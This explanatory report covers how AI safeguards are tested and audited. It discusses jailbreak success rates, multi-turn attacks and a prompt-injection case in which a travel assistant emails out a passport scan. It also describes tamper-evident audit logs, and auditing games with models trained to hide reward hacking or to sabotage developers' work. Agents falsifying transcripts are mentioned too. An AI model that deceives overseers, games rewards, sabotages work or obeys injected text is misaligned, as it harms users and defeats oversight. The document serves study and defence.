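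FAR.AI's July 2026 tests allow a rough comparison of human skill with automation. FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, in five risk areas, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. On Grok 4.5, the random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks and the expert-guided ones found 385, which are success rates of about 6 per cent and 77 per cent if each attack counts once. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The expert-guided attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more risk areas.

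Neither approach found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Expertise made a large difference against weak safeguards, but these tests detected no difference against strong ones. However, random search is about the least capable kind of automated attacker, since it doesn't use refusals to improve its next attempt. The auditor agent in Song and Qi's ANCHOR, which learned from refusals, succeeded where single requests had mostly failed. A fair comparison would test experts against that kind of attacker, with the same target, budget and rule for success.

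### Attack success rates and repeated attempts

The most common result of a red-team test is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

Testers count different things as an attack when they calculate an attack success rate (ASR). An attack may be one message, one conversation, or one harmful request that the attacker may try many times. *CompanionSafe* uses "ASR@K" for the success rate in conversations of K turns, but a similar label elsewhere may mean success within k separate attempts, so readers can confuse the two.

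A real attacker can usually try again, so a low rate per attempt may be less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The same calculation helps in judging a test that found nothing. If Merrow's red team makes 100 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could easily still be 1 per cent, because a system with that rate would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

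Small improvements to a defence that already stops most attacks also matter more than they seem to. A defence that stops 96 per cent of attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts, while one that stops 99.4 per cent would have about a 45 per cent chance.

Real attempts are rarely independent, though. If the target always gives the same answer to the same message, sending it 100 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, because p rises as she learns. A developer that notices the attempts can lower p by closing the account or tightening the safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

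An average can also hide differences between requests. If half of the requests on a list succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1 per cent. But for a request picked at random, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is only about 43 per cent, not the 63 per cent the formula gives. Testers can avoid relying on the formula by making 100 attempts at each request and reporting how many requests succeeded at least once.

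### Hours and dollars

Some testers report how much effort an attack took instead of how often it worked. The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has tested, so by 2025 finding another one was not very informative, but the time it needed to find one had changed a great deal. Its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new attack.

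That improvement did not extend to every kind of harm or every model. Davies says his team took about five hours to break one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to break it for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break. The institute found much less progress with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can cheaply remove the training that makes these models refuse and can switch off any monitoring, and the developer cannot repair copies that have already been downloaded.

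The Indian Express reported in May 2026 that the team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problems and reports back.

FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. Its search cost about $58 for each working universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and puts the cost for those models above $14,200. After 1,500 failures in a row, it is unlikely that more than about 0.2 per cent of such attacks would work. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. The 0.2 per cent estimate applies only to attacks assembled from the same public techniques, and an expert team with a new idea might succeed in an afternoon.

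Time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". Each figure is how long one team took to find its first successful attack, so it depends partly on luck. It also depends on what the team already knew, as the 10-minute result shows. The institute was probably right to expect that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but until the developer fixes the problem, a novice who can copy a published attack may need only minutes. In Davies's experience, his team has also come up with more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress, so two systems that each took five hours to break, a year apart, may not be equally strong.

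### What single prompts and refusal rates miss

Many safety tests send the target one message and score the reply. Anthropic criticised this practice in *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the main objection, that people escalate gradually and "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user, as Petri's auditor does. The target fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

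In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but the figure for long conversations was 56 per cent. The two tests used different standards, because the longer one also checked whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Still, a developer who had run only the single-message test would have had little reason to test further.

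Cisco (2026) compared single prompts with conversations on a larger scale, testing 15 models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations containing another 6,986 prompts. The table gives the success rates for five of the models, as reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The last column, which is not from Cisco, applies the formula above to the single-prompt rate, using 4.8 attempts, the average number of prompts in a conversation.

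| Model | Single prompt | Conversation | 4.8 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 86% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

Claude's and Grok's higher rates in conversations are about what one would expect from giving the attacker more chances. GPT-5.4's rate was twice what extra chances would explain, so gradual persuasion may have been a particular weakness. Nova Micro and two other Amazon models did better in conversations than on single prompts, which nobody could have predicted from the single-prompt scores. The calculation is crude, because the two sets of prompts differed and some requests were surely easier than others. Each model also had fewer than 100 conversations on average, so the gap between Claude's 16 per cent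 and GPT-5.4's 25 per cent could be partly due to chance.

Changing a model's settings mattered as much as changing the model. With its reasoning mode switched on, Grok's rate in conversations fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that Cisco's researchers found no such difference reported in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. Cisco sells security products, so it stands to benefit from its conclusion that customers need protection outside the model. It also tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. But its basic finding, that single-prompt scores do not reliably predict how well a model resists attacks in conversation, agrees with Anthropic's.

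Anthropic also objects that refusal rates don't account for the downside of refusing harmless requests, and it wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A model should refuse to carry out a cyberattack but still explain how a company can defend itself against one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index based on that balance in December. One component checks whether models still refuse under common attacks.

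Scores can also shift because of mundane details in how a test is written or graded. Ryan mentions that they can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on the order of the answer options. Kumari notes that an AI judge may pass a reply containing harmful information because the reply also contains a warning. The judge has more text to misread when the simulated conversation is long.

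### Reassurance and information

A company can truthfully announce that experts spent six weeks red teaming its model and that it fixed the problems they found. This will probably reassure readers, but they won't know whether the experts looked at fraud or only at biological weapons, whether they attacked the product on sale, or what they would have counted as a successful attack.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks two questions from her scientific training: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Six weeks of attacks on a model's biology safeguards may support a claim about how well those safeguards withstand attackers of similar skill, but not the claim that the model is safe. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an AI agent's laboratory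 results may not carry over to a particular use.

After reading the system card for Claude 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist imagined a company that released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that it had checked enough, and asked, "Wouldn't its 'system card' look a whole lot like this document?" He was writing mainly about alignment tests, but the question also applies to red teaming, because a report that would read the same whether the safeguards were strong or weak is not evidence about the safeguards.

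Measures of effort are a reasonable answer to this, because they could have come out differently. The UK institute could have needed ten minutes again instead of seven hours, and FAR.AI's search could have broken all four models for under $300. A model can also fail a retest. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing against it, which could have revealed an old weakness that had returned.

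These measures still need a stated scope. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* argues that readers should be able to see what the evaluators tested, what they compared it with, the threshold they used, which protections were on, the kind of attacker they assumed and the remaining uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of institutes, which also produced the planning guidance, asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand the results and use them responsibly. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra falls short of that. It describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no hours, budget or success rate, and refers readers to the system card for more.

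Even a well-described result is easier to use for comparison than for estimating danger. An attack that takes seven hours of expert work may deter someone who is just curious, but a determined group could spend months. Passing a retest shows only that the old attack no longer works. Merrow's red team found the calendar route because the plan gave the team two more days after the hotel email had failed.

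## What does an audit trail record, and how is later alteration exposed?

Merrow's product manager can learn why calendar access is off from the audit trail only if somebody recorded the reason. He also needs some assurance that nobody has altered the record since the launch.

### What goes into the trail

Ojewale and colleagues want the trail to begin before training and continue for as long as anyone uses the system. The table lists the main entries they ask for, each with a question it could help answer later.

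| Stage | What the company records | A later question |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, collection method, licences, filtering rules, version of the resulting dataset | Did the model learn from customers' private messages? |
| Training | Base model, code version, settings, dataset version, resulting checkpoint | Which data went into checkpoint 44? |
| Evaluation | Tests, test data, results, known limitations | Did anyone test it with calendar invitations? |
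| Approval | Who approved it, for what use, on what evidence and conditions | Who agreed to launch without calendar access? |
| Deployment | Model version, prompts, filters, tools, user groups, people who can change or withdraw the system | What was running on the day of the complaint? |
| Monitoring | Usage, repeated checks, incidents, who investigated them and what they decided | When did the company first learn of the problem? |

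A company that adapts another firm's model usually can't fill in the first row for that model. Its own trail starts with a record of the exact version it received, where it got it, what the licence allows and which of the provider's documents it relied on.

The audit trail records decisions in three types of entry. An approval permits an action, such as using a dataset or releasing a model to more customers. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for instance that the evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible, gives the reasons and conditions, and lists the versions it covers and the supporting documents.

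Most companies have some record of these decisions, but it may be in an email thread, while the technical record is in the software that trains and releases the model. Someone then has to match the two using dates and memory. Keeping both in one sequence shows whether the approval came before the release and whether it covered the version customers received.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a design with three layers. Emitters, small pieces of code attached to tools the developers already use, produce an entry whenever something notable happens, such as the end of a training run. These go into an append-only store, where people can add entries but cannot quietly change existing ones. An auditor's interface lets a reviewer check that the store is intact, pick out everything about one model or release, compare two releases, and export a selection. The system can also log these exports, to record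 who looked at the evidence.

They wrote a small Python library to show that this is practical. A developer adds a few lines to a training script, and risk staff record their decisions by answering prompts in a separate tool, without touching the code. They did not measure how much the emitters slow the work down. *AuditableLLM* (2025) describes a system that makes an entry for every update to a model during training, and reports that this adds 3.4 milliseconds to each step, a slowdown of 5.7 per cent. Its experiments used a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model, so the percentage could be quite different in a full training run.

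### From a complaint back to an approval

The example of the fictional bank with the mortgage assistant shows how an investigator would use the audit trail. Months after launch, a loan officer passes on a complaint from a customer who followed the assistant's guidance. The bank's underwriters later told her that the product it recommended did not suit her income. The bank's compliance staff work backwards from the complaint. The outline comes from Ojewale and colleagues, but the dates, versions and names below are invented.

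The customer used the assistant in the mobile app on 3 February. The investigator filters the trail for releases to mobile users and finds that the bank switched the assistant on for them on 20 January, using version 2.3 of the model. She then looks for the last change of settings before the conversation and finds that on 29 January an engineer replaced prompt template 16 with template 17, which instructs the assistant to recommend a single product instead of comparing several.

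The test results for version 2.3 date from 12 January, so the bank had tested the model with the old template, and she finds no test of template 17. The entry for those results lists as a limitation that few of the test customers had irregular incomes.

That leaves the approver. Daniel Osei, the head of model risk, had approved version 2.3 for web users only. For mobile users he signed a waiver, which let the bank go ahead before it had finished testing whether the recommendations suited customers' incomes. The waiver ran out on 31 January, three days before the conversation, and nobody renewed it. Here it is, in the fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose for every event:

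| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| event_id | 004817 |
| timestamp | 2026-01-19T16:42:08Z |
| system | release-approvals |
| actor | Daniel Osei, head of model risk |
| event_type | RiskWaiver |
| model_id | mortgage-assistant-2.3 |
| dataset_id | service-transcripts-v6 |
| deployment_id | mobile-2 |
| details | Release to mobile users before the suitability test is complete. Expires 31 January 2026. Reason: the web pilot produced no complaints. See risk assessment 212. |
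| prev_hash | 9f3c… |
| curr_hash | 2ab8… |
| sig (optional) | Digital signature |

The technical record shows an ordinary release and Osei's files show a properly limited waiver, so the investigator could not have found the lapse from either one alone. A program could have found it in February. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each sector add its own rules to the shared format, such as requiring an approval before any high-risk release. A similar rule could raise an alarm when a waiver expires while the system is still running.

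She still doesn't know whether template 17 caused the bad advice. An audit trail records the order of events but not their causes, so the bank has to interview staff and examine the conversation. The trail may not contain the conversation's text, because Ojewale and colleagues prefer to store a summary or fingerprint of it there and keep the full text in a more restricted log.

### What agents add

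*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording every action an agent takes in an entry with eight fields. It covers every action because, while a chatbot's mistake is usually in one of its replies, an agent may take thousands of actions over hours or days, and the harm may come from their order.

For the hotel email that fooled Merrow's assistant, the entry for the outgoing message would include what the model proposed to do (send a passport scan to an outside address), which safeguards checked the proposal, the result of each check, and whether a person approved it. It would also include the exact command that ran and its result. The other three fields would record the action's origins: the documents the agent had read, including a fingerprint of the hotel's confirmation, the versions of the agent and its tools, and any other agent that had requested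 the action. An investigator could follow these fields from the leaked passport back to the hotel's email.

The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that its form varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it. But in a Petri audit, that reasoning can be the only sign that a target noticed a problem and kept quiet. Without it, the trail would show only that the target didn't mention the problem, not that it had noticed it.

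Separate fields also make the record much easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the one time a particular safeguard had checked a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured records returned just the correct one. They designed both the incident and the questions, and a company with a mature logging system would probably do better than their plain text search, but the advantage of labelled fields over loose text is believable.

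An audit trail also needs to record an agent's permissions at the time of each action, because its authority may change or expire during a long task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, are most concerned about actions that carry valid credentials but nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. These actions look legitimate because they pass every formal check. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

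The problem gets worse when agents at different companies delegate to each other. Suppose Merrow's assistant asks an airline's agent for a seat to Lisbon, and the airline's agent buys one in business class. Merrow's log contains the request and the airline's log contains the purchase, but the companies disagree about what Merrow asked for. In the Flight Recorder's design, the airline's entry would include the fingerprint of Merrow's original request and a signed statement of what was authorized, perhaps one economy seat for under €300.

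This works only if both companies keep such records for long enough and in formats that someone can match. Surapani and colleagues add that agents in the middle of a chain may summarise or drop the original instruction, so the last agent acts on a version the customer never saw. Companies may also refuse to show each other their logs. For that case, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to an entry, with a fingerprint and a few harmless details such as the model version. The other company can then check that the entry exists and hasn't changed without reading the rest.

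### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

The fingerprints are hashes, short codes of fixed length that a hash function computes from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same code. SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 256-bit (32-byte) codes.

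Storing a hash beside each entry would catch accidental damage but not a dishonest employee, who could change the entry and then replace its hash. So each hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two pieces of data are joined end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses an agreed starting value, h_0. For three entries this gives:

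h_1 = H(h_0 ‖ e_1)
h_2 = H(h_1 ‖ e_2)
h_3 = H(h_2 ‖ e_3)

Suppose someone at Merrow wants to make checkpoint 41 look better than it was, and changes its recorded number of unauthorised purchases from 14 to 1. The hashes in this table are fictional and have four characters instead of the usual 64.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoint 41 made 14 unauthorised purchases in 2,000 bookings | 7c1a | b25e |
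| 2. Checkpoint 44 made 1 unauthorised purchase in 2,000 bookings | e93f | 5d08 |
| 3. Ruth Hallam approves checkpoint 44 with calendar access off | 04bd | c671 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets b25e for the first entry but finds 7c1a in the store, and knows that something is wrong. If the employee has replaced 7c1a with b25e, the first entry passes, but the second now gives 5d08 where the store has e93f. The employee can replace that hash too, but to hide the change to one number he has to rewrite every hash up to the end of the chain.

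The last hash therefore depends on the whole history. Suppose two histories of the same length end in the same hash. Unless someone has found two different inputs with the same hash, the final step must have had the same input in both histories, so the last entries match and so do the hashes before them. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the two histories are identical. Anyone who wrote down 04bd in March can check in June whether any of the three entries has changed.

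The calculation works only if the same entry always produces the same bytes. Ordinary log formats can write one number in several ways or order the fields differently, and an unaltered record would then fail the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a stricter format to prevent this.

A chain gives the least protection to its last entry. If the employee deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. If he edits it and recalculates its hash, no later entry holds the original hash to reveal the change. Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those made to the final event.

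### Proving one entry among a million

To check a chain, a person has to recalculate it from a known point, which may require seeing entries that don't concern her. For example, a customer's lawyer might want proof that Hallam's approval was in the trail in March, but Merrow would prefer not to hand over a million records of other people's travel.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing in pairs. With four entries, the program first hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single code, the root:

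p = H(H(e_1) ‖ H(e_2))
q = H(H(e_3) ‖ H(e_4))
root = H(p ‖ q)

To prove that e_3 is in the tree, Merrow hands over e_3 and two hashes, H(e_4) and p. The lawyer hashes e_3 herself, combines it with H(e_4) to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the root that Merrow gave out in March, e_3 was in the tree then. She learns nothing about the other entries except their hashes.

A proof for a tree of four entries needs two hashes, a tree of eight needs three, and each further doubling adds one. A tree of a million entries needs 20, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

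A recorder periodically closes a tree and starts another. The Flight Recorder did this every 100 events in its main tests. It hashes each root together with the previous one, so the trees form a chain and a missing tree leaves a gap. The trees also let it catch the changes to the final event that the simple chain had missed, because the last tree already included that event's hash. Events that arrive after the last tree closes aren't protected this way until the next one closes.

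### Signatures and outside witnesses

The methods so far work only if somebody has a trustworthy copy of a hash or a root. If Merrow holds the only copy, an administrator with enough access can rewrite the whole chain, recalculate every hash and present a record that shows no sign of alteration.

Digital signatures make alterations harder to hide. The recorder signs each root hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so an employee without the private key can't produce a convincing replacement. The auditor has to get the public key from somewhere other than the log, because a forger could sign with his own key and put the matching public key beside the signature.

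Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature shows only that the holder of a key signed something, not what that person meant. If a customer approves "sort out my trip to Lisbon", her signature proves that she gave the assistant some authority, but not that she wanted a seat in business class. They don't expect cryptography to solve this, and recommend asking the person again before consequential actions. Signatures also don't expose changes the company makes to its own records, since it has the key and can sign the altered version.

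Once Merrow publishes the latest root outside the company, it can't change anything the root covers without contradicting the published copy. It could deposit the root with an auditor, a timestamping service or a public register that only accepts additions. Bindschaedler and colleagues put theirs on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. In their comparison, this is the only option that doesn't require the two sides of a dispute to agree beforehand on whom to trust.

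Publishing the roots also exposes a company that keeps two versions of its log and shows each to a different audience. Each version is a valid chain, so checking one alone cannot reveal the deception. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system caught none of their ten attempts at this before the roots were public and all ten afterwards.

Most companies probably don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or public register may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. For Merrow's release records, emailing the latest root to an outside auditor every evening would provide much of the benefit of a blockchain.

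### Limits of an intact record

These methods protect entries only once they are in the trail. If an engineer changes a prompt through a route that has no emitter, the trail has no entry for the change and every hash is still correct. The Flight Recorder can reveal a missing batch of events but not an event that never reached it.

A hash chain also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If Hallam's tester types "1 in 2,000" when the result was 14, the chain will preserve the error. Agents can also produce false content, as they did when they falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Recording an action through an emitter in the software that carries it out is safer than relying on the agent's own account, though an intruder who controls that computer can feed the emitter false information.

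The methods also cannot detect changes made before anyone outside has a hash. A company that decides in June to publish the root of its March records proves only that the records have stayed the same since June. The interval between publications determines how much an intruder can change without being detected. For an agent that takes one action a second, publishing after every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of records exposed. A company can also give itself more time to alter records by publishing late, so somebody outside has to notice when a root is overdue.

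A published root doesn't contain the records. If Merrow loses them and has no copy, the root shows that a log existed but not what was in it.

Missing events have partial remedies. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the software that handles every tool call inside protected hardware, which can prove to outsiders that the code is unmodified, but they have not built this. An easier method is to compare the trail with records that other people keep. If Merrow's email provider delivered 5,210 messages for the assistant last week and the trail has 5,207, the difference of three needs explaining.

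### Two systems and their costs

A company might also lose records by accident if its computer crashes at the wrong moment. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, builds a recorder to address this problem. When a program writes to a disk, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to the disk. If the recorder reports success during that time, the agent may send an email and then lose the record of it when the power fails.

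Beshane's system, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, records each decision by a safeguard to allow or block a request, and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record had reached the disk. A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand that the company produce the matching record, so the company can't delete it without risk of exposure. If a write fails, the system stops accepting decisions rather than leave a gap in the records. That protects the evidence, but in a product like Merrow's it could stop bookings until someone fixes the fault.

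Waiting for the disk makes the system much slower. With four workers sending requests, the fast mode took a median of 142 microseconds (millionths of a second) per decision and handled about 27,000 decisions a second. The mode that waits for the disk took a median of 16 milliseconds and handled about 242 a second. Increasing the number of workers to eight hardly changed that rate and raised the time per request to about 32 milliseconds, because the system writes one record at a time to keep the records in order.

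The Flight Recorder looks much faster, at a median of 48 microseconds per event, but its paper reports no wait for the disk. The paper's measurements show that a plain log takes 20 microseconds, so the recorder adds about 28, although the abstract describes all 48 as added time. Each event takes up 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to close a tree and prepare its root for publication.

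Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Publishing ten times as often would raise the secondary blockchain's cost to about $23 and cut the exposed period from 100 seconds to 10. These costs are rough projections from computing work measured on a test network and assumed prices.

The speeds of the two systems are not directly comparable because the systems record different things, one is in Python and the other in Rust, and each team used a single computer. Most of the Flight Recorder's tests used artificial events, and only 38 events came from real agent sessions. Beshane, an independent researcher, tested one simple text-matching rule, and rebuilt the system because its predecessor's published prototype had not reproduced the claimed performance. Independent measurements of both systems would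 be valuable.

They also leave different gaps. The Flight Recorder protects against a company rewriting its own history but doesn't guarantee that the latest events survive a crash. Beshane's receipts protect against that loss, but he publishes nothing outside the company, so a dishonest holder of the signing key could still drop recent records or keep two versions. For Merrow, a 16-millisecond delay is trivial beside the seconds a flight booking takes, and 242 decisions a second is nearly 21 million a day. Merrow could reasonably wait for records to reach the disk before making payments or sending email, keep a faster log for searches, and publish the roots of both logs.

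### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes some record-keeping compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 18 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period for logs.

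Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. If the bank's customer had complained in September about a conversation in February, the AI Act would have allowed the bank to have already deleted the logs, although financial regulation might have required it to keep them. Article 12 also covers only what the system records automatically, so a company could comply with it and still have no good record of why an executive waived a test.

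These duties don't apply yet. Companies had expected most of the high-risk rules to take effect in August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

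Many systems will never be subject to these rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that even in a listed field, a system may be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares work for a person, provided it doesn't materially influence the decision or profile people. A mortgage assistant that explains products might be exempt from rules that would apply to one that assesses borrowers. Merrow's travel assistant would probably not be high-risk.

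The Act requires traceable records but not hash chains or signatures, so an ordinary database could satisfy Article 12 if it contained the right events. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail on methods. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the postponement gives Europe's standards committee time to finish them, and that a company which follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal will be presumed to comply.

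Two standards on logging are in development. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN. The ballot on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, while the European standard, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. The European draft is the one meant to support the AI Act, and it refers to the international standard. According to a summary by the German engineering association VDE, it includes requirements for choosing which events to log, for monitoring after release and for what the instructions tell users.

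### Records and privacy

The records most useful to an investigator are often also the most intrusive. A complete trail of Merrow's assistant would contain thousands of people's passport details and show where they went, with whom and at what price. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log becomes a valuable target for attackers. It can also be used to monitor employees, and Ojewale and colleagues say the existence of logs should never justify doing so. They recommend recording as little personal content as possible and logging every access to what is kept.

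Storing a hash in place of the data doesn't keep easily guessed values confidential. A hash can't be reversed, but someone can hash possible values and look for a match. If Merrow stored the hash of a date of birth, a laptop could test every date in the past century almost instantly. Beshane acknowledges this limitation in his own system.

Bindschaedler and colleagues store the contents separately from the proof. The chain contains hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool, while the full record of each event is encrypted with its own key and stored elsewhere. Merrow could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and she could not read the others. But the recorder derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

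Deletion is the hardest case because European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased, whereas a hash chain depends on nobody removing anything. If the contents are encrypted, a company can make a record unreadable by destroying its key, without changing the chain. But destroying the key to one customer's event is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. The company also has to destroy or replace the batch key, after making new arrangements for any other events in the batch that it wants to keep. The batch key is derived from a master key, so the company presumably has to make sure that nobody can use the master key to recreate it.

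Even then, the hash, the time and the name of the tool stay in the chain, and someone may be able to identify the customer by combining them with other records. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies the law. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person, and how long the company keeps them.

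## How often do auditors find a fault that was planted on purpose?

Merrow's auditor agents reported one unauthorised purchase in 2,000 bookings, but Ruth Hallam couldn't know what they had missed, because nobody has a list of the assistant's real faults to compare with the report. Anthropic had the same problem after auditing Claude Opus 4. It faced the question "Did our audit catch everything?" and had no direct way to answer it.

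In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a particular fault, and a second group investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. The organisers then compare the second group's answer with the actual fault. After enough games, they can estimate the detection rate, which is the share of planted faults that a given kind of auditor finds.

### A hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams of people a model with a secret objective. Three of the teams worked out the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

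The fault could plausibly arise in ordinary training. Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, which scores answers according to what people are supposed to prefer. If the reward model has quirks, the model in training may learn to exploit them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a copy of the faulty model was trained in three stages. The model was first trained on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations or needless decimal places. It then learned to exploit those quirks, and finally to hide this from anyone who asked. The copy might explain photosynthesis correctly and then recommend a documentary nobody had asked for. It also exploited quirks that its later training had left out, which suggests that it had learned a general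 aim of scoring well with reward models. An auditor can easily notice an odd recommendation, but it is much harder to work out that the recommendation and the needless decimal places have the same cause.

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start afresh each time, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave the model to its investigator agent. A single investigator found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and tended to stick to an early theory. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The agents' most important tools were interpretability tools and a search through the training data, which are unavailable to an outsider who can only chat with a model.

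Anthropic developed its agents on the same game it used to test them, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar fault. The company tried to prevent this but still lists the overlap as a limitation.

Its other two agents had higher success rates. The evaluation agent built tests that distinguished a model with a named behaviour from one without it in 88 per cent of runs. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The broad red-teaming agent uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person still had to pick them out of its many transcripts. Producing a transcript that shows an unknown behaviour is harder than recognising a known one, and explaining a hidden objective is harder still, so we can infer little from the 88 per cent about how often an audit would find a fault nobody suspected.

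### Three saboteurs

Anthropic's models write research code, generate training data and monitor other agents inside the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit would notice a model that was trying to sabotage that work. They used a lighter version of Anthropic's full pre-release procedure, including the person who reads the results.

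The researchers used five models, all based on a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. The two benign models were that version itself and a copy trained further on documents about how Claude should behave. To make the other three, the saboteurs, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, collected its answers, deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained the saboteurs on what was left. Two were trained on answers from a model told to be subtle, and the third on answers from a model told to do as much damage as possible. One of the first two was also trained on fictional documents about why Claude had turned against the company. The paper calls all three saboteurs "overt" because none was trained to hide from auditors.

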